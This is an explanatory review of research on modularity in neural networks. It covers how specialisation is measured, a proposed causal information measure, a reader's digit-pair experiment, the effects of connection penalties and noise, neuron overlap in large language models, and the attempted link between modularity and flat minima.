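Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a small extra network to read each digit from a module's activity, silenced a module and recorded how much worse the digits could be read, and checked how far a module's activity stayed the same when only the other module's digit changed. All three measures showed weak specialisation even where Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only near Q's maximum. With 25 neurons in each module, a Q above 0.4 means that fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections between the modules are present in each direction.

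*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an earlier version of the study, used modules of 100 neurons and a somewhat different set of measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when less than 1 per cent of the possible connections remained. The third, based on the weights that matter most to each digit, rose substantially from about Q = 0.4. At Q = 0.35, a network could have almost no functional specialisation.

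The likely reason is that the task needs only one bit, but even a few dozen connections can carry far more, and nothing in the training penalises a module for learning about the other digit. Specialisation became stronger when Béna and Goodman made the modules smaller or removed connections between them, and weaker when the two digits tended to be the same. This partly fits the connection-cost theory, since scarce resources encouraged separation, but it also means a moderate connection cost could make the wiring more modular without separating the functions.

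The numbers don't apply directly to the retina experiments. The maximum Q for *g* equal groups is 1 − 1/*g*, so the median of 0.42 that Clune and colleagues got with a connection cost may be close to the maximum for two groups (0.5) but is well below the maximum for four (0.75).

The functional measures also had limitations. When each module had a separate output and the more confident one decided the answer, one module often ended up making all the decisions while the other supplied context. The measures recorded low specialisation because the deciding module could recognise both digits, though Béna and Goodman noted that this is arguably a division of labour too. Modules with many connections between them also lost much of their specialisation as soon as they began to communicate, so the same network could look modular at one step and not at the next.

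### Modules that no single neuron reveals

All these measures sort individual neurons or units into groups, which assumes that neurons are the right pieces to sort. Suppose a network represents two unrelated quantities, *u* and *v*, with two neurons whose activities are *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. Later layers can recover *u* from half the sum of the activities and *v* from half the difference. Silencing either neuron makes both quantities wrong, so the network appears to have no modules. But removing the sum of the activities while keeping their difference erases *u* and leaves *v* unchanged.

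The two quantities are separate, but along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Whether the network counts as modular therefore depends on the basis, the set of axes the researcher uses to describe its activity. Lange and colleagues had already relied on this when they predicted that a penalty on squared weights would have little effect on modularity, because rotating the axes changes the modularity score but not the penalty.

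Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this dependence into a three-level scale. At the strictest level, two functions must use different neurons. At the next, the researcher may rotate the axes before dividing up the activity. At the loosest, the researcher may apply any reversible linear map, within a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. At each level they looked for a double dissociation, a test from neuroscience in which removing one part should impair the first function and spare the second, and removing the other part should do the reverse.

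Researchers trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves over time, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus; in the other, it indicates which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus units, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks.

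The softplus networks showed a double dissociation at every level, with an index of 0.59 for neurons, 0.73 after a rotation and 0.70 after a linear map. The tanh networks had an index of 0.00 for neurons, and searching for a better way to sort the neurons raised it only to 0.08. A rotation raised it to 0.37 and a linear map to 0.47. Earlier work had correctly found no modular structure in such networks by the neuron-level test.

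A freer search will usually find more separation, so part of the increase could come from the search itself. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by testing on data they hadn't used to find the directions, and they report controls suggesting that the structure was already present in the networks. Small differences between levels are less trustworthy. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't do worse than the best rotation. The softplus networks still scored slightly lower with the linear map, so the search must have missed a better one.

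Larger networks gave a similar pattern. In the vision model Swin-Base, Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style. When they could only sort neurons, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 1.1 times as often in the part meant for style as in the part meant for content. The ratio rose to 7.2 after a rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. This evidence is weaker than that from the recurrent networks, because Saha and colleagues compared representations without testing whether removing one part left the other function working.

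The 2022 team had begun to suspect the same problem. After advice from Quintin Pope, they considered defining modules as subspaces, or sets of directions in a network's activity, instead of groups of neurons. The definition affects which causes could produce modules. For example, separating functions along directions that every neuron shares would not obviously reduce a penalty on connections between neurons. The choice of definition may not matter to someone who wants to edit one function of a trained network, as long as they know the directions.

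### The search for a "True Name"

Later in 2022 the team proposed a new measure. They said the missing piece was a "True Name", Wentworth's term for a mathematical definition that still matches the intended concept when someone optimises hard for it. The near-copies that dropout produced show what goes wrong without one. Wentworth added that researchers can often recognise a good definition by its exact relations to others, as with force, mass and acceleration.

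The team wanted to measure the information that passes between parts of a network. They argued against using weights because a strong weight may carry no information, for instance when it leads to a unit that never switches on. Counting the numbers sent along a connection is also a poor measure. If the receiving unit responds only to whether its input is positive, it receives one bit per input when half the inputs are positive and about 0.47 bits when nine in ten are, however precise the numbers.

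Mutual information seems the natural replacement. It measures how much knowing the activity of part *B* reduces uncertainty about part *C*:

I(B : C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [ P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c)) ]

Mutual information is an unreliable measure of communication between two parts when they share an input. The team imagined a network that counts the ducks in a picture and separately counts the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts rise together and have high mutual information even if the parts never communicate. The same problem arises in the ring network. If its first input is a fair coin toss, units *a* and *b* share one bit of mutual information, though no connection joins them.

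Subtracting whatever *B* and *C* both share with the input *A* does not repair the measure. In an ordinary network, *A* fixes both *B* and *C*, so the subtraction always leaves zero, even when *C* relies on *B*. The team compared this to one person factorising a large number and telling another the answer. The second person could in principle have worked out the factors from the number, but in practice they have learned something.

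The team's solution was to intervene. They would run the network over its training data and record how often each part takes each value. Then they would run it again, but overwrite *B*'s activity with values drawn from its usual range, chosen without regard to the current input, and record how *C* responds. The proposed measure is

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ]

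The term do(B = b) means that the researcher sets *B* to *b* instead of waiting for it to take that value. Forcing the duck count to change does not change the shadow count, so the measure is correctly zero. The measure is also zero between *a* and *b* in the ring network.

However, the formula as written fails in a simple case. Let *A* be a coin toss, let *B* copy *A*, and let *C* be 1 when *A* and *B* differ and 0 otherwise. In normal running they never differ, so P(c = 1) is zero. When someone sets *B* at random, *C* is 1 half the time, and the formula divides by zero. Replacing P(c) with the frequencies seen during the intervention avoids the division by zero but wrongly gives a measure of zero, because *C* is 1 half the time whichever value *B* has, even though changing *B* flips *C* on every input. To get the expected one bit, the researcher has to calculate the effect for each input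 separately and then average.

The team had no proof that the measure was right and were most unsure about which values to give *B*. They had checked it only on a coin-toss thought experiment, not on a trained network. They had also not compared it with the measures that take less compute, or settled how to apply it to parts that span several layers and send information both ways.

They also had yet to turn the measure into a modularity score. One idea was to measure the information exchanged across every possible split of the network in two, then divide the average by the minimum. A layer of 64 units has about 9 × 10¹⁸ such splits, so they planned to sample them and use faster measures to guide the search. They hoped to learn from experiments, among other things, whether any faster measure tracks the slower one well enough.

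### One property or several

The measures may disagree because they are noisy estimates of one property, in which case researchers should improve them or take an average. Or they may measure different properties that share a name, as height and weight are both measures of size. An average would then be meaningless, and every conjecture about modularity would have to specify which property it concerns.

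Psychologists routinely face this problem because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the trait it is meant to measure. Its scores should agree with those from other tests of the same trait, especially tests that use different methods, and should not rise for unrelated reasons. They should also predict the outcomes that the theory of the trait implies.

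A simple calculation can separate noise from a real difference. Suppose a researcher scores many networks with two measures, then scores them again with fresh test images and new random starts for the clustering. The correlation between a measure's first and second scores is its reliability. If both measures gauge the same property and their errors are independent, the correlation between them should be about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With invented reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, that is

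√(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72

An observed correlation near 0.7 would suggest one property measured with noise, but 0.2 would be far too low for noise alone to explain.

Researchers should compare the scores themselves, not just the verdicts of "modular" or "not modular". Two similar scores can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, so the team's reported disagreement between weights and derivatives is weaker evidence than it sounds. The same applies to Filan's rerun, at least without its figures.

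The results of Lange and colleagues are harder to explain as noise, because random errors would not produce agreement within each family of measures and disagreement between families across networks of different widths and depths. Part of the agreement within a family may come from shared methods, though. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part can't be evidence that those measures detect learned modules. The agreement among upstream measures is more convincing because it appeared only with training.

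Béna and Goodman's three functional measures showed similar trends even though they worked in quite different ways, which makes their agreement more convincing. They had also rejected an earlier measure, a readout trained on a module's full activity, because it could recognise the digits very well even when the module's internal connections were random. They fixed this by forcing the information through a layer of five neurons. The gap between these measures and Q also looks systematic, since specialisation stayed low over a wide range of wiring. In the recurrent networks, measures based on neurons and measures based on subspaces differ because they define modularity differently, so more data would not remove the disagreement.

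On this evidence, several of the measures probably capture different properties. Checking each measure on networks with known structure, and testing what it predicts, would give stronger evidence. For example, someone who hopes to freeze the part of a network that holds a goal could freeze the parts each measure identifies, train the rest on something new, and see which measure best predicts whether the frozen function survives. A low cut or a high Q would matter for that purpose only if it helped predict that survival.

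## A trial with pairs of digits, and what small tasks cannot show

The team's June 2022 list of ten experiments began with a replacement for the retina task. A network would take two handwritten digits, *x* and *y*, and calculate *ax* + *by*. Every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the researcher would change *a* and *b*. The network would not receive these numbers as inputs, so it would have to adjust to each change from its errors alone. It would always have to recognise two digits, and *a* and *b* had enough possible values to sample goals at random, as the fine-tuning explanation required.

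Much of the list did not involve changing goals. The team proposed adding noise, on the theory that a network that can't fit everything learns to discard information and ends up with sparser connections. They also wanted to know how modular networks are before any training. If signals in an untrained network die out after a few layers, its distant parts are already nearly independent and training has to connect them, whereas if signals spread everywhere, training has to separate the parts. The list also included comparing the measures of modularity and studying flat minima in two different ways.

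Other researchers have since produced evidence on connection penalties, noise, size and untrained networks, for their own reasons. Results on the digit-pair proposal came sooner.

### The trial

A reader tried it and posted the result in the comments. The reader glued two MNIST digits side by side and trained a network with two units in its second-to-last layer for 100 epochs, minimising the squared error. In one arm the goal was always *x* + *y*. In the other it was *ax* + *by*, with *a* and *b* redrawn at random every 10 epochs from the nonzero whole numbers from −8 to 8. For the last 10 epochs both were 1, so the two arms finished on the same goal. With 256 possible pairs of *a* and *b*, there was about an 87 per cent chance that none of the nine randomly drawn goals repeated.

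The reader had a clear idea of what a modular solution would look like: two separate digit recognisers that meet only at the end. In such a network, changing one digit should leave many activations alone. So the reader kept one half of the image fixed, put different digits in the other half, and compared the resulting lists of activations, *v* and *w*:

score = |v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

A score of 0 means nothing changed. The score was 0.68 ± 0.02 over four runs with the fixed goal and 0.55 ± 0.05 over about four with varying goals, roughly a fifth lower. The reader left out one or two runs in which a network trained on varying goals failed to predict anything.

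The reader thought varying the goals had some effect but could not say whether a fifth was a little or a lot. The reader was also unhappy with the score but had not found a better one. The post hid the numbers so that other readers could guess first, which is a small habit worth copying.

### How strong the numbers are

The post doesn't explain what ± stands for. If it is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the difference is √((0.02² + 0.05²)/4) ≈ 0.027, and the *t* statistic for the difference of 0.13 is 0.13/0.027 ≈ 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap that large about 1 per cent of the time. If ± is instead the standard error of each average, *t* is 0.13/0.054 ≈ 2.4, and chance would produce such a gap about 7 per cent of the time, which is inconclusive.

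The first reading is more natural, since the reader used the figure to describe how stable the score was across runs. On that reading the score probably fell, but this doesn't show whether the networks became more modular.

### What the score can't detect

When *v* and *w* have the same length, the score depends only on their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

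score = √(2(1 − cos θ))

A score of 0.68 corresponds to a similarity of 0.77, and a score of 0.55 to a similarity of 0.85. Similarity can rise this much even in a network where every unit responds to both digits, as long as each unit responds a little less strongly to the change.

For example, suppose two units have activities (3, 1) for one digit and (1, 3) for another, which gives a score of 0.89. Adding 2 to every activity gives (5, 3) and (3, 5), and the score drops to 0.49. Yet each unit's activity still differs between the two digits by the same amount, and the next layer can subtract the extra 2 through its biases, so the network's answers can stay the same.

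The score can even rank two networks in the wrong order. A perfectly modular network with two equally active groups of units, one for each digit, scores √(1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.68 if the activities of the changed digit's group have a similarity of 0.54. A completely tangled network with an overall similarity of 0.85 scores 0.55, so it looks more modular. A dead network, whose activations never change, gets a perfect 0. The reader was right to leave out the failed runs, but a surviving network that had partly failed could also have lowered the average, and the post gives no accuracies that would rule this out.

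### A task that doesn't reward separation

A better score would still have left a problem with the task. Modular networks are supposed to win under varying goals because a change of goal affects only one part of them. Here, many tangled networks can adapt with an equally small change. Suppose the two units before the output hold *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*, apart from a constant, instead of *x* and *y*. Every goal is still within reach, because

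ax + by = ((a + b)/2)(x + y) + ((a − b)/2)(x − y)

To compute 3*x* − 5*y*, a network that holds *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* needs final weights of −1 and 4, while a network with one digit in each unit needs 3 and −5. In both cases training changes only the final layer, however mixed the digits are in the earlier layers. Varying *a* and *b* therefore favours networks that keep both digits recoverable, which doesn't require keeping them in separate parts. Under the looser definitions of Saha and colleagues, which allow a change of axes, the layer that holds *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* would count as modular anyway.

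The comparison between the arms also lacked two controls. One is a fixed goal with unequal weights, such as 3*x* − 5*y* throughout. When the goal is *x* + *y*, a unit that detects a loop in either half of the image can serve both digits. With unequal weights the network has to distinguish left from right, which might lower the score even if the weights never changed. Unequal weights also make the answers larger. They ran from 0 to 18 in the fixed arm but could run from −144 to 144 in the other, with much larger errors as a result. The team's list had included a comparison with a fixed *ax* + *by*.

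The other missing control is a goal that changes in a non-modular way. Every 10 epochs, the network could get a new goal that doesn't require recognising the digits, such as a random weighted sum of pixels from the whole image. If the score fell just as far, changing the goal would be enough to explain the drop, whether or not the goals shared subtasks. A random table of answers for each pair of digits would not work as this control, because the network would still have to recognise both digits. Both arms should also train on the final goal for the same length of time. In the trial, one arm trained on *x* + *y* for 100 epochs and the other usually for 10.

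Twenty more runs would have fixed the statistical weaknesses (the small number of runs and the unexplained ±), but not the flawed score, the missing controls, or the use of a task in which tangled networks adapt as easily as modular ones.

### Penalising connections on several tasks at once

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) later ran a larger test of connection penalties, partly on the same kind of input, in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five rules at once. Given two numbers *a* and *b*, the network had to output *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), each as a separate block of seven binary digits. In one version, the numbers were given as a pair of MNIST images. During training, they added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to or near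 zero.

To find the weights used for a rule, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much the rule's output changed. They then kept the weights with the largest effects, up to a quarter of each layer, and set the rest to zero. The reduced network did better on that rule than on the others.

The digit-pair version can't answer the 2022 reader's question, because the five goals never changed. It also can't show that the penalty caused the specialisation, because all 30 of its networks had the penalty. Shi and colleagues compared networks with and without the penalty only on numbers in binary form. They scored how far the importance of the selected weights was concentrated on single rules, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete specialisation. After 5,000 epochs, the median score in the deepest of the three hidden layers was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with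 a weak one and 0.88 with a stronger one. The first layer stayed much less specialised. A penalty on squared weights, at the same strength, gave larger and less selective sets of weights.

These scores are better evidence than the test with reduced networks, because part of that test's result follows from the network's design. Each rule has its own output units. The weights leading to the multiplication units do not affect the addition answer, so the procedure never selects them for addition. Keeping only the addition weights therefore disconnects multiplication from its output, and multiplication would get worse even if the hidden layers were not modular at all. The test's more informative result is that a small set of weights is still enough for addition.

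Another experiment ran two of the reduced networks in sequence. The addition network computed *a* + *b*, and the multiplication network multiplied that answer by *a* to give *a*(*a* + *b*). This worked well, but it also worked without the penalty, where the sets of weights were larger and more diffuse. The procedure only passes a finished answer back in as a new input, so it should also work with the complete network if that network adds and multiplies accurately, which makes the result weak evidence for separate internal parts.

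The retina experiments with a connection cost had already pointed to the main finding, but they gave no basis for predicting the difference between early and late layers. The two halves of the retina share no pixels, so a network can process them separately from the first layer onwards, whereas the five arithmetic rules use the same two numbers, so it makes sense for a network to share their early processing. Shi and colleagues also point out that they defined the rules and gave each its own output, which leaves open whether similar parts would appear if nobody had separated the tasks in advance.

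### Noise that grows with activity

The team planned to add random noise of a fixed size to the images and labels. A reader of their posts later suggested that noise in general should favour modular solutions. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) put the noise inside the network instead and found that some kinds produce modules and others don't, a distinction the team had not considered.

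Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. A modular solution would have four separate channels. The variance of the noise on each hidden unit was proportional to |*h*|^α, where *h* is the unit's activity. With α = 0 the noise is additive, with the same variance regardless of the unit's activity. With α = 1 it resembles the Poisson noise of real neurons, which grows as they fire faster, and with α = 2 it is multiplicative. Four clear groups of connections appeared for α = 1 and α = 2 but not for α = 0.

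For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues derived the extra squared error that the noise causes:

ΔL = σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α

Here *h_j* is the activity of hidden unit *j*, *W_ij* is the weight from that unit to output *i*, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Training reduces this extra error along with the ordinary error, so the noise acts as a penalty.

The simplest possible case shows why α matters. A linear network has to copy two inputs to two outputs through two hidden units. It can give each input its own unit. Or it can mix them, with one unit carrying (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and the other (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2, and undo the mixing at the output. Both give perfect answers. If the input is (1, 0), the hidden activities are 1 and 0 in the separate design and about 0.71 each in the mixed one. The penalties, in units of σ², are:

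| Noise | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson-like (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Additive noise amounts to a penalty on squared weights, which is the same for both designs. Poisson-like noise favours separate units when only one input is active at a time, and Qian and colleagues got modules from a linear network trained that way. Multiplicative noise produced no modules in a linear network. It did produce them in networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones, though the algebra is only approximate for those networks.

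The formula also gave them a penalty that produced modules without any noise. The penalty worked less well with units whose output levels off for large inputs. Dropout also produced modular wiring, probably because switching a unit off at random is a form of noise that grows with the unit's activity. The groups matched the four channels of the task, unlike the near-copies that dropout produced in the networks of Lange and colleagues.

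Qian and colleagues also checked that the wiring changed with the task. When they blended two of the four inputs before applying the functions, the first layer formed three groups and later layers formed four. When they blended two of the outputs instead, the first layers formed four groups and the mixing moved to the last layer. The digit-pair trial had no check like this, where the researcher knows what structure should appear and can see whether the measure finds it.

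If the 2022 team had run their noise experiment and found no modules, they might have ruled out noise as a cause of modularity. That would have been a mistake, because they would have tested only noise whose size didn't depend on the units' activity. A toy task was well suited to showing that the kind of noise matters, because the difference is algebraic and is as clear with four inputs as with more.

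The amount of data is harder to learn about from one small task. The number of training examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs, *D*. To discover that an output doesn't depend on some input, the network needs examples that lie close together in every dimension at once. Qian and colleagues estimate the requirement as

N ≈ βD(L/Δx)^D

where *L* is the range of each input, Δ*x* is how close two examples must be, and β allows for imprecision. With an invented ratio of 5 and β = 1, two inputs need 50 examples, four need 2,500 and eight need more than three million. Success on the retina, where the network sees every possible image, says almost nothing about whether the same pressure would find twenty subtasks in a realistic amount of data.

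### Separate neurons in large language models

The strongest evidence that large networks divide up their work comes from models that nobody trained to be modular. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to getting a task right, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems in a pair by how sensitive the model's answer is to that neuron.

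Han and colleagues then compared the most important 0.1 per cent of neurons for each pair of tasks, measuring overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. They also replaced the activity of one task's important neurons with the activity for the wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

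This functional modularity is fairly loose. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their most important neurons. Tasks in different domains share few, but still about 60 times as many as two random sets would, partly because important neurons cluster in the same layers. The contrast also depends on the cut-off. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05 per cent of neurons but only 1.4 times for the top 5 per cent, so the specialised neurons seem to be a small group within a much more mixed network.

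The size of the damage depends on the method too. In the one model where Han and colleagues compared methods, feeding in activity from the wrong answer lowered performance within physical reasoning by 14.9 points, but replacing the activity with its average lowered it by only 1.8. Both methods did less damage to other domains, so the separation between domains holds under either one, but much of the larger drop came from giving the model misleading information. For social reasoning, the main intervention showed no statistically significant difference between domains.

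Tasks in the same domain also tend to have similar wording, and seven of the nine physical tasks used the same format with two worked examples. Han and colleagues checked whether similarity of meaning could explain the pattern. Groups based on neuron overlap matched the four domains better than groups based on sentence similarity, with agreement scores of 0.78 and 0.39, where 0 is chance. Domain still predicted overlap after they controlled for sentence similarity, though less strongly than when they controlled for cruder measures of meaning.

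They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both problems in a pair right 77 per cent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and GPT-2 scored lower because it tended to prefer the same answer to both problems. Its overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as between them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the remaining effect was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Han and colleagues conclude that the organisation depends on the model being able to solve the tasks.

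The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't isolate the effect of ability. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and was trained differently. A stronger test would follow a single model as it learns.

The results don't show a simple effect of size either, the cause the 2022 team had wanted to test. Among the six large models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 4.3 at 123 billion. The larger model had the higher ratio in one family but the lower ratio in another. Perhaps size matters mainly because a model has to be large enough to learn the tasks.

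A toy task could have suggested the mechanism Han and colleagues favour, in which separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other. They didn't test that mechanism, and small networks are still a good place to test it. But nobody could have predicted from a toy task where the divisions in a language model would fall. In the retina and digit tasks, the experimenter chose the subtasks and the only open question was whether the network would separate them, whereas nobody marked out physical and social reasoning in the text that language models learn from.

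### Overlap before training

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) followed a single model through the start of its training, using the same method to find important neurons. They trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, from scratch twice and measured it at every step on 14 tasks from the same collection.

Some of the structure was there before training began. Two tasks tested whether the model matches "this" or "these" to a singular or plural noun, one with regular nouns such as "boys" and the other with irregular ones such as "axes". With random weights, these tasks already shared 15.3 per cent of their most important neurons, where random sets would share 1 per cent. A third version, with an adjective before the noun, shared less than 3 per cent with either. Li and Li use an average of 4.2 per cent from those related pairs as their baseline, so the initial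 overlap is 3.6 times the baseline. It would be about 15 times the baseline if they used random sets, so the multiple depends heavily on which baseline is chosen.

An untrained model can't have learned a module for grammar. Li and Li leave the cause open, but it is probably partly that two prompts with the same layout, differing in the same place, send similar signals through random weights. In the larger models too, some of the overlap within domains could come from the form of the prompts and the design of the network. GPT-2 is an imperfect check on this because it is trained and has a different design. Running the same analysis on untrained copies of the six large models would give a better baseline.

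Training then greatly increased the overlap between the two noun tasks. In one run, it stayed roughly flat for 17 steps, jumped at step 19 and jumped again at step 80, after which the tasks shared more than half of their important neurons. The other run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. On the physical tasks, which the model had barely begun to learn, overlap within the domain stayed about equal to overlap with other domains, apart from a brief burst. These results fit the GPT-2 result and avoid comparing two different models, although they still compare different tasks.

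The evidence is narrow because it covers only two runs of one model, a handful of closely related grammar tasks, and the first part of training. The runs also differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other settings. Li and Li list these limits, along with eight explanations that their measurements ruled out.

The 2022 team could probably have found the initial overlap in a small random network with two similar inputs, since their proposal to measure networks before training did not require a language model. They would then have known that a measure can indicate shared or separate parts in a network that has learned nothing. A small task could not have shown when the jumps happen in language models, or at what size those models start to learn physical reasoning.

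Li and Li have written down predictions for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. They will say it has crossed the threshold for physical reasoning only if three conditions are met: its error on those tasks falls steadily to below 90 per cent of the starting value, the overlap rises to more than 1.5 times the baseline and stays up for at least five steps, and the rise comes after the learning begins. If the overlap rises without learning, or the model learns the tasks without a rise in overlap, the result would count against their account.

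## The attempt to link modularity to flat minima

Experimenters add connection penalties, noise and changing goals to training. The 2022 team also looked for a cause of modularity that might operate in ordinary training. A flat minimum is a trained solution whose loss rises slowly when someone changes its parameters. The team called it a broad basin, picturing the loss as a landscape and training as a walk downhill. They hoped to show that modular solutions are flatter minima and that training finds flat minima more easily than sharp ones. Training would then favour modular networks even with a fixed goal and no connection penalty.

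### The case for the first link

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth (2022) gave an intuitive argument for the first link. A lot happens inside a module, but it passes only a little information to the rest of the network, so there should be many ways to rearrange its insides without changing what it passes on. These rearrangements don't affect the loss, so a modular network's parameters should be free to move in many directions.

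A commenter objected that the whole network is also a module, so the same argument applies to it. A rough count suggests that this objection is serious. Suppose a network has 100 parameters, one output and 10 training examples. Keeping the output fixed on every example imposes 10 conditions and typically leaves 90 free directions. If the network is instead split into two modules of 50 parameters, and each must keep its own single output fixed, each module has 40 free directions, for a total of 80. Fixing each module's output therefore leaves 10 fewer free directions than fixing only the network's output.

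Bushnaq agreed that the argument lacked a step and might even support the opposite conclusion. Bushnaq's own reason for expecting the link was that modularity seems connected to abstraction, abstraction to generality, and generality to flatness. This reasoning can easily fail because correlation isn't transitive. If *A* and *B* have a correlation of 0.6, as do *B* and *C*, the correlation between *A* and *C* can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

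The team tested the first link and reported in June 2022 that experiments with simple networks on the retina task seemed to support it. They asked for replications. Neither that post nor their August post on flat minima gives any figures from these experiments, so a reader can't tell how many networks they compared, how much flatter the modular ones were, or how they got modular networks after alternating goals had failed to produce them.

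The method matters because the obvious alternative, a connection cost, also leaves some units with no outgoing connections. Changing the weights into such a unit doesn't affect the network's output, so the network would have extra flat directions whether or not it was modular. A fair test would compare modular and tangled networks with the same number of working connections.

### The result of August 2022

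The team's theoretical work went further. CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, worked out what makes a minimum flat when a network fits its training data perfectly. The derivation is simplest for a network with one output and squared error. Let *f*(*x*, θ) be the output for input *x* with parameters θ, and let *y*(*x*) be the correct answer. The loss is

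L(θ) = ½ Σ_x (f(x, θ) − y(x))²

Suppose training has reached parameters θ̂ at which every answer is correct, and someone then moves the parameters by a small amount δ. The loss has no slope at a minimum, so the rise depends on its curvature:

L(θ̂ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Differentiating the loss twice gives the entry in row *j* and column *k*:

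H_jk = Σ_x [ (∂f/∂θ_j)(∂f/∂θ_k) + (f − y) ∂²f/∂θ_j∂θ_k ]

At a perfect solution *f* − *y* is zero for every training example, so the second part disappears. If *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the output, the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter, then

H = Σ_x g(x) g(x)ᵀ

Substituting this into the expansion shows that the loss rises by about ½ Σ_x (g(x) · δ)², where g(x) · δ is the first-order change in the network's output on x. The curvature is therefore zero in exactly the directions that leave every training output unchanged to first order.

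The team treated each entry of *g* as a "feature", a function of the input that one parameter controls. The entry *H_jk* is the product of features *j* and *k*, summed over the training data. If this sum is zero, the two features are orthogonal, meaning they don't overlap on those data. The eigenvectors of *H* are directions in parameter space whose combined features are orthogonal to one another. Moving a distance *t* along one of these directions raises the loss by about ½λ*t*², where the eigenvalue λ is the squared size of that combined feature over the data. A minimum is therefore flat if the network has few independent features or its features are small.

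Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 and the model is θ₀ + θ₁*x*, with features 1 and *x*. Over these inputs, the squares of the first feature sum to 3, the squares of the second sum to 2, and the products of the two sum to 0. So *H* is diagonal, with entries 3 and 2, and the loss rises in every direction.

Now suppose the model is θ₁*x* + θ₂(2*x*). *H* has rows (2, 4) and (4, 8) and eigenvalues 0 and 10. Raising θ₁ by 2 and lowering θ₂ by 1 changes the output by 2*x* − 2*x* = 0, so this direction is flat. This model has two parameters but only one independent feature.

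### From features back to modules

The second model is flat because its features are redundant, which is different from being modular. Separate modules may even make a minimum sharper, because modules that handle unrelated parts of the input may have features that overlap very little. Suppose two features each have a squared size of 2 and an overlap of *c*. The eigenvalues are 2 + *c* and 2 − *c*, and the area of the basin at a given height is proportional to 1/√(4 − *c*²), which is smallest when *c* is zero. So for features of a given size, the most independent pair gives the smallest basin.

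The team still had another way to connect modules with flatness. A module passes on a short summary and discards everything else, and discarding information can create flat directions, as Vivek Hebbar had proposed three months earlier in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (2022). Hebbar explained that a network with *N* parameters and *k* training examples usually has at least *N* − *k* directions in which its training answers stay fixed, because each example removes at most one. It can have more if the output gradients for some examples are linear combinations of the others.

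Dependence becomes more likely when a network stops distinguishing between examples. If two inputs produce the same activity at some layer, they have the same gradient for every parameter after that layer. In a modular retina network, the final unit receives only two answers, one from each side. The 256 images therefore reduce to four cases, and the gradients for that unit's parameters take at most four different values.

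But a tangled network can discard as much information as a modular one, because the retina task requires only a yes-or-no answer. Someone would have to show that modular networks discard more than other networks that give the same answers.

In the discussion of Hebbar's post, Bushnaq suggested that a modular network might also have less extreme eigenvalues. Less extreme eigenvalues alone wouldn't make its minimum broader, because the area of the basin depends on the product of the eigenvalues. A basin with eigenvalues of 5 and 5 has only three-fifths of the area of one with 1 and 9, even though the totals are the same.

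### Becker-Kahn's objections

Spencer Becker-Kahn, who was in the same research mentoring programme as Hebbar, criticised both posts in comments and then in a longer note in September 2022.

One objection was to the word "feature". Interpretability researchers normally use it for something the network computes, such as the activity of a unit that detects dog heads. The features in the derivation are derivatives of the output. The two coincide in the team's example, which added up 1, *x* and cos *x* with adjustable weights, but not in most networks. Take a network with two weights and one ReLU unit:

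f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x)

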